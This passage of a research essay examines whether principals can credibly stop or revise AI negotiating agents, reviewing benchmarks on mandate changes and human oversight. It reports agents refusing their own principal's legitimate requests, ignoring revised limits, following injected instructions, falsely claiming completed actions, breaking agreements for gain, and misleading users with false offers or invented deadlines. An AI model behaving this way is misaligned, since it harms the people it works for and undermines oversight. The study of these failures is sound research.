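Stopping an agent halfway through a series of linked actions can make matters worse. Suppose the restaurant chain's agent has cancelled the lease on a storage unit and is about to sell the ovens inside. If head office stops it then, the chain has to find somewhere to put the ovens. The agent should complete such steps together or have a tested way to undo the first. Zhu and Cai find that the evidence for this kind of recovery is weaker than the evidence that agents can act in more places, and that some of the recovery evidence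 comes only from test environments that researchers can reset.

A late stop can still limit the damage. If all forty of the chain's agents have the wrong price list, stopping them after three sales saves the other 37 machines. It also prevents further disclosures and preserves a record for a court or arbitrator. But it doesn't bring back the first three machines, so a late stop doesn't belong among the nine in ten.

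### What evidence would settle the question

An experiment could present the same seller, with the same demand, to four groups of buyers. The first group would be told that she can't intervene, the second that she can stop the talks for good, the third that she can stop them and return with new terms, and the fourth that she can rewrite the mandate at any time. If the analysis is right, buyers will offer about as much to the seller who can stop the talks for good as to the one who can't intervene, and they will treat the seller who can return like the one who can rewrite. Low offers to the seller with the final stop would count against the analysis, especially if the buyers understood and believed the rule.

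A version with threats would have to let the threatener choose between a harmful threat and a surrogate one. Oesterheld and colleagues didn't test this choice, because they supplied the threats and allowed the models only to give in or refuse. They acknowledge that the equivalent response is harder to define when the target can do something else, such as run positive ads to counter negative ones. Having the principal stop the agent is another such response. It would be useful to measure how often threateners return to the harmful threat when they learn that the principal can do this.

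The researchers could also put mistakes in some mandates and record how many the principals catch before the agent signs. Marketplaces could report how often sellers who stop an agent relist the same item within a week, and at what price, since a laboratory can't supply those figures.

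## How well agents follow instructions that change midway

The estimate of a stop button's value relied on invented figures for how often a mandate goes wrong and how often the principal notices. Researchers have begun to measure quantities close to both, and have also tested whether agents follow changed instructions. If agents don't, the power to revise a mandate reduces the principal's credibility and gives her little in return.

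### A limit that rises on the third turn

Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench is the most direct test. It contains 252 bargaining situations from 18 areas of everyday life, such as refunds, rent, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each situation has seven versions, one for each tactic the counterpart uses, including lowball offers, false deadlines and injected instructions, which makes 1,764 scenarios. The counterpart follows a fixed formula, so every agent faces the same opponent.

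Liu ran 17 open-weight models (downloadable by anyone) on 1,435 of the scenarios. An agent succeeded if it reached a deal within its mandate when one was possible, walked away when none was, and broke no duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, succeeded in 75% of scenarios and the four weakest in 6% to 8%. A simple program with fixed rules succeeded in 92%, so the tasks can be done, although its author knew how the scenarios were built.

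In the 30% of situations where the principal tightens the limit on the third turn, 15% of the agreements reached after the change broke the new limit. Nearly all of these would have been acceptable under the old limit (13% of agreements reached after the change). At that rate, if a baker raised her floor from $2,400 to $2,600, about one in eight of the deals her agent then made would be at a price like $2,450. The figures don't show whether the agents had forgotten the new limit or had seen it and ignored it.

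Across all the talks, agents broke at least one duty in 48% of the 13,755 agreements, and the rate ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. A principal's refusal to sign would not have fixed all of these breaches, because it can't take back a disclosure. In 16 of the 17 models, agents told the counterpart their principal's limit more often than they agreed to a deal beyond it.

A price limit is easier to protect. When Liu put a program between one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and its binding actions, deals beyond the limit fell from 4% of runs to none and unauthorised steps fell from 12% to 2%, but disclosures did not fall. The baker can therefore change her floor more reliably by changing a number in the contract tool than by sending her agent a message.

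The scenarios are synthetic and in English, the principal is simulated, and the tests included no frontier models from the leading laboratories. The tests also covered only tightening, where an agent that misses the message makes a sale the principal didn't want. If she lowers the floor and the agent misses the message, it will lose a sale she wanted. The counterpart's formula doesn't account for whether the mandate can change, so the benchmark measures obedience but not credibility.

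The agents in Liu's tests followed revised instructions far too often for their misses to make a principal's demands more believable. After a change, roughly 85% of agreements respected the new limit. A chance of just over 30% that the agent will follow a revision is enough to undo a demand for 70 out of 100.

### Acknowledged, then forgotten

An agent's confirmation that it has understood a change is weak evidence that it will follow the change. In the workplace-chat experiment by Wei and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B carried out a task in 69% of runs after the requester had cancelled it directly. It would acknowledge the cancellation, then do the task a few turns later when the condition for starting was met.

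The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it had the opposite fault. With no policy on who could cancel a promise, it dropped one in 89% of runs when a colleague without that authority told it to. An agent like that might remember the baker's corrections but also accept one from the pizzeria.

A policy telling the models who had authority did little to stop the forgetting. When Wei and colleagues had five models keep a written record of their promises and whether each was still owed, four stopped forgetting. With both the record and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

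Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found a similar pattern in general tasks. They turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations where the user revises the request along the way. In a trial of 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated information. Eight models also fully solved fewer tasks this way than when they received the final request in a single message. Listing the requirements still in force before answering raised the average score on another set of tasks from 0.367 to 0.467. A principal who changes one term would therefore do better to resend the whole mandate.

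It may be better still to put foreseeable changes in the original mandate. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) includes tests in which an agent tries to cancel a subscription and the company obstructs it. When the user had ruled out retention offers beforehand, none of 1,343 such attempts across 17 models ended with the agent accepting an offer or a pause. Turning down an offer is easier than bargaining over a price, so these results are only loosely comparable with Liu's. But the baker could write at the start, "if another buyer offers more than $2,400, raise the floor to that offer", and then wouldn't have to step in when the café called.

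In freight negotiations, a broker's price limit can change without human involvement. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes brokers who bargain with carriers over thousands of loads a day while an internal pricing model updates what each load is worth. It proposes a design in which an ordinary program calculates every offer and the language model only puts it into words. The program also guarantees that it never lowers an offer, so a carrier that has been offered $1,800 won't be offered $1,700 next. This protects the carrier from one kind of tightening, but it doesn't make the broker any firmer in refusing to pay more.

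### Agents that refuse their own principal

An agent trained to resist pressure may also resist its principal, the person it works for. Li and Shi built PrincipalBench, a set of 75 conversations, to test agents whose principal stays involved while a counterpart probes for secrets and concessions. They compared 13 models on 36 of the conversations, using one system prompt without loyalty instructions and two with them.

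Nine models harmed the principal in no more than about 20% of trials, three did so in 53.6% to 75.3%, and one fell in between. Harm here includes refusing a legitimate request, leaking a secret, and giving way. The three worst models failed almost entirely by refusing. They missed an instruction in 67% of trials and leaked something in only 3%. In one kind of test, the principal asks for a summary of her own notes about a sale, and an over-cautious agent withholds them from her.

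An agent like that might also refuse a correction to its mandate, but Li and Shi didn't test this. According to Liu's comparison of benchmarks, no PrincipalBench conversation includes an updated mandate.

One experiment connects the two benchmarks. Li and Shi wrote seven loyalty rules for the system prompt, and Liu gave them to Qwen3.5-9B. With the rules, the model followed injected instructions in 10% of the relevant runs, down from 57%. But it also closed deals in only 26% of runs, down from 59%, and its overall success rate fell from 30% to 23%.

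### Promises that fail without an override

The pizzeria has reasons to doubt an agent's promise even if the baker doesn't change her mind. Suppose the agent promises to write on Thursday when the drive belt has been fitted. If the agent runs only when it receives a message, it won't be running on Thursday unless the pizzeria writes first.

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often chat assistants make promises of this sort. They tried 293 requests, such as "remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", in five setups. One gave the assistant no tools, and another gave it basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one means of following through: a scheduler, a memory, or a way to pass the task to human staff.

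Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, given no tools and no information about when they would run, failed in 45.9% of responses. They promised something they couldn't do in 37.2% of responses and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, but it also judged the replies, including its own. Because the judge tended to flag too many failures, Tang and colleagues adjusted for false alarms and still put the open-weight failure rate at 31.5% or more.

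They tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Change in failures with no tools (percentage points) | Change with a scheduler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can remember | −20.9 | None |
| Tell it to call the right tool or say that it can't help | −40.6 | −4.4, but it wrongly refused 8.8 points more often |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite the bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 |

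None of the remedies made the models reliably use the scheduler they had. The test involved promises to users, and nobody has repeated it with promises to a counterpart. The checking approach seems the most useful for a negotiating agent, because software could hold back a message such as "I'll keep it for you until Friday" until the agent had recorded the reservation.

Agents also break agreements they could keep. In Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, pairs of agents discussed how to share a stock of resources, then each decided separately how much to take. If they took too much between them, both got nothing. Across 720 games of four rounds each, agents abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of rounds. Some worked out a new plan from scratch, as though they had never proposed the old one. Others went back on a plan when they noticed a more profitable option. For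 the one pairing tested, showing each agent the other's projects in full barely changed the rate, from 14.8% to 13.8%.

A language model did the labelling, and its agreement with human labels on a sample of 40 rounds was mostly moderate. The agents were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine frontier models in six one-off games where players announce their moves beforehand, and concluded that the models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

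No principal intervened in either experiment, so locking the instructions wouldn't have prevented the failures. Such failures needn't ruin a deal, though. If the seller's agent broke its word 17% of the time, a buyer who spends 20 on inspection and transport to gain 60 would still expect to net about 30. A deposit would protect the pizzeria better than a lock, because it covers both a forgetful agent and a baker who changes her mind.

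### Whether people notice in time

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. People approve requests out of habit and tend to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. They also lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared to take over when they most need to. The paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from programmers using coding agents.

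In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what it should have done. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Another group first wrote rules about what the agent could do alone, what it had to ask about and what it could never do. They received about 11 requests each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Including those their rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of all overreaching actions went through.

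The second arrangement resembles a mandate with an "ask me first" band, like the ones in Liu's benchmark. People weren't more careful when they were asked fewer questions. Their catch rates of about 40% and 60% exceed the 30% needed to justify a stop in the earlier expected-loss example, but are well short of 90%. A principal who has to spot a problem without any prompt might do worse.

More effort doesn't always help either. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the output of coding agents, but missed silent defects because they never produced the evidence that would have revealed them. They were about as confident on tasks where they found few of the defects as on tasks where they found most of them. Similarly, the baker could read every message about price and warranty without comparing the serial number with the one on her new mixer.

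Many users stop checking what their agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request for approval didn't make clear what the action would do (some reports involved both). All the reports involved damage, so they don't show how often review succeeds.

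*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners grant permissions, points out that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed when a user refuses one. If the baker turns down $2,450, her agent might return with an offer of $2,650 that includes a $200 delivery allowance, and she would have to recognise it as the same deal.

The principal also depends on what her agent tells her. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations in seven games with eight models. In some, the agent could consult a simulated user, who saw only their private conversation and whose approval was needed for a deal. In 14.3% of games, the agent misled or improperly pressured its user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the counterpart had offered $48. Another said it would complete the deal unless the user objected within two minutes,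 though there was no time limit.

Even so, agents with an active user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7.0% when the user gave guidance only at the start, and it disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you". Locking the instructions after the briefing could therefore keep about half the benefit of involving the user. Some of the other half may come from answering the agent's questions, which a lock could allow if the answers didn't change the floor. The agents' misconduct towards counterparts roughly doubled when a user was present, and it persisted when the user was passive.

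A firm can test its supervisors by planting known errors in an agent's output and recording which ones they catch, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. The restaurant chain could occasionally put a false price in a deal awaiting approval, using software to prevent that deal from closing. It could then use the results to decide how long its agents must wait before signing.

### The missing experiment

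No published test appears to vary what the counterpart knows about the principal's power to revise the agent's instructions. Pan and colleagues come closest, because they vary the user's involvement while keeping the bargain the same. But they don't vary what the counterpart believes about that power, so the higher earnings they found don't show that overrides leave credibility intact.

The same bargain could be run with a mandate that nobody can change, one that the principal can change secretly, and one whose changes the counterpart sees. The visible version should come in two forms, with and without a day's notice. For the earlier examples, the theory predicts the following:

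| Power to revise | Final offer against a floor of 70 | Buyer asked to spend 20 first | Threat that Alice chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70 | Spends it | Burning money |
| Secret | 1 | Refuses | Negative ads |
| Announced as it takes effect | 1 | Refuses | Negative ads |
| Announced a day ahead | 1, held open for a day | Spends it, if he can finish within the day | Burning money, with a one-hour deadline |

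The counterpart would have to be able to check the rule, since it might take an unproven claim that the mandate is locked for a bluff. In half the runs where the principal can revise the mandate, it should never do so. If buyers make low offers in those runs too, the talks will break down because the principal could have revised the mandate, even though it never did.

Researchers would record the final terms, the share of talks that fail, and the number and type of threats. They could also count the turns an agent needs to apply a revision. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) similarly measures recovery after a user changes goals in a customer-service conversation. Researchers could add a private planning stage before each public message to see whether the buyer had considered waiting for a revision. *When Agents Lie* (2026) uses such a stage to identify promises that an agent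 already intends to break.

A null result would be hard to interpret if the buyers were all language models. Liu notes that current models often fail to exploit a counterpart's limit even when they know it, so they may also fail to exploit a floor that can move. Before making an offer, each buyer should therefore predict how the seller would respond to an offer of 1. If a buyer predicts that she would lower her floor but still offers 70, that is evidence against the theory. A buyer who predicts a refusal hasn't understood the situation, and a more capable model might behave differently. Human buyers, paid according to their results, would provide a useful comparison.

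The experiment needn't be expensive if agents play both sides. About 200 negotiations per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in breakdowns from 10% to 20%. Using human principals would cost more, but at least some runs need them, because using a simulated principal wouldn't reveal how often a busy baker would notice a mistake.
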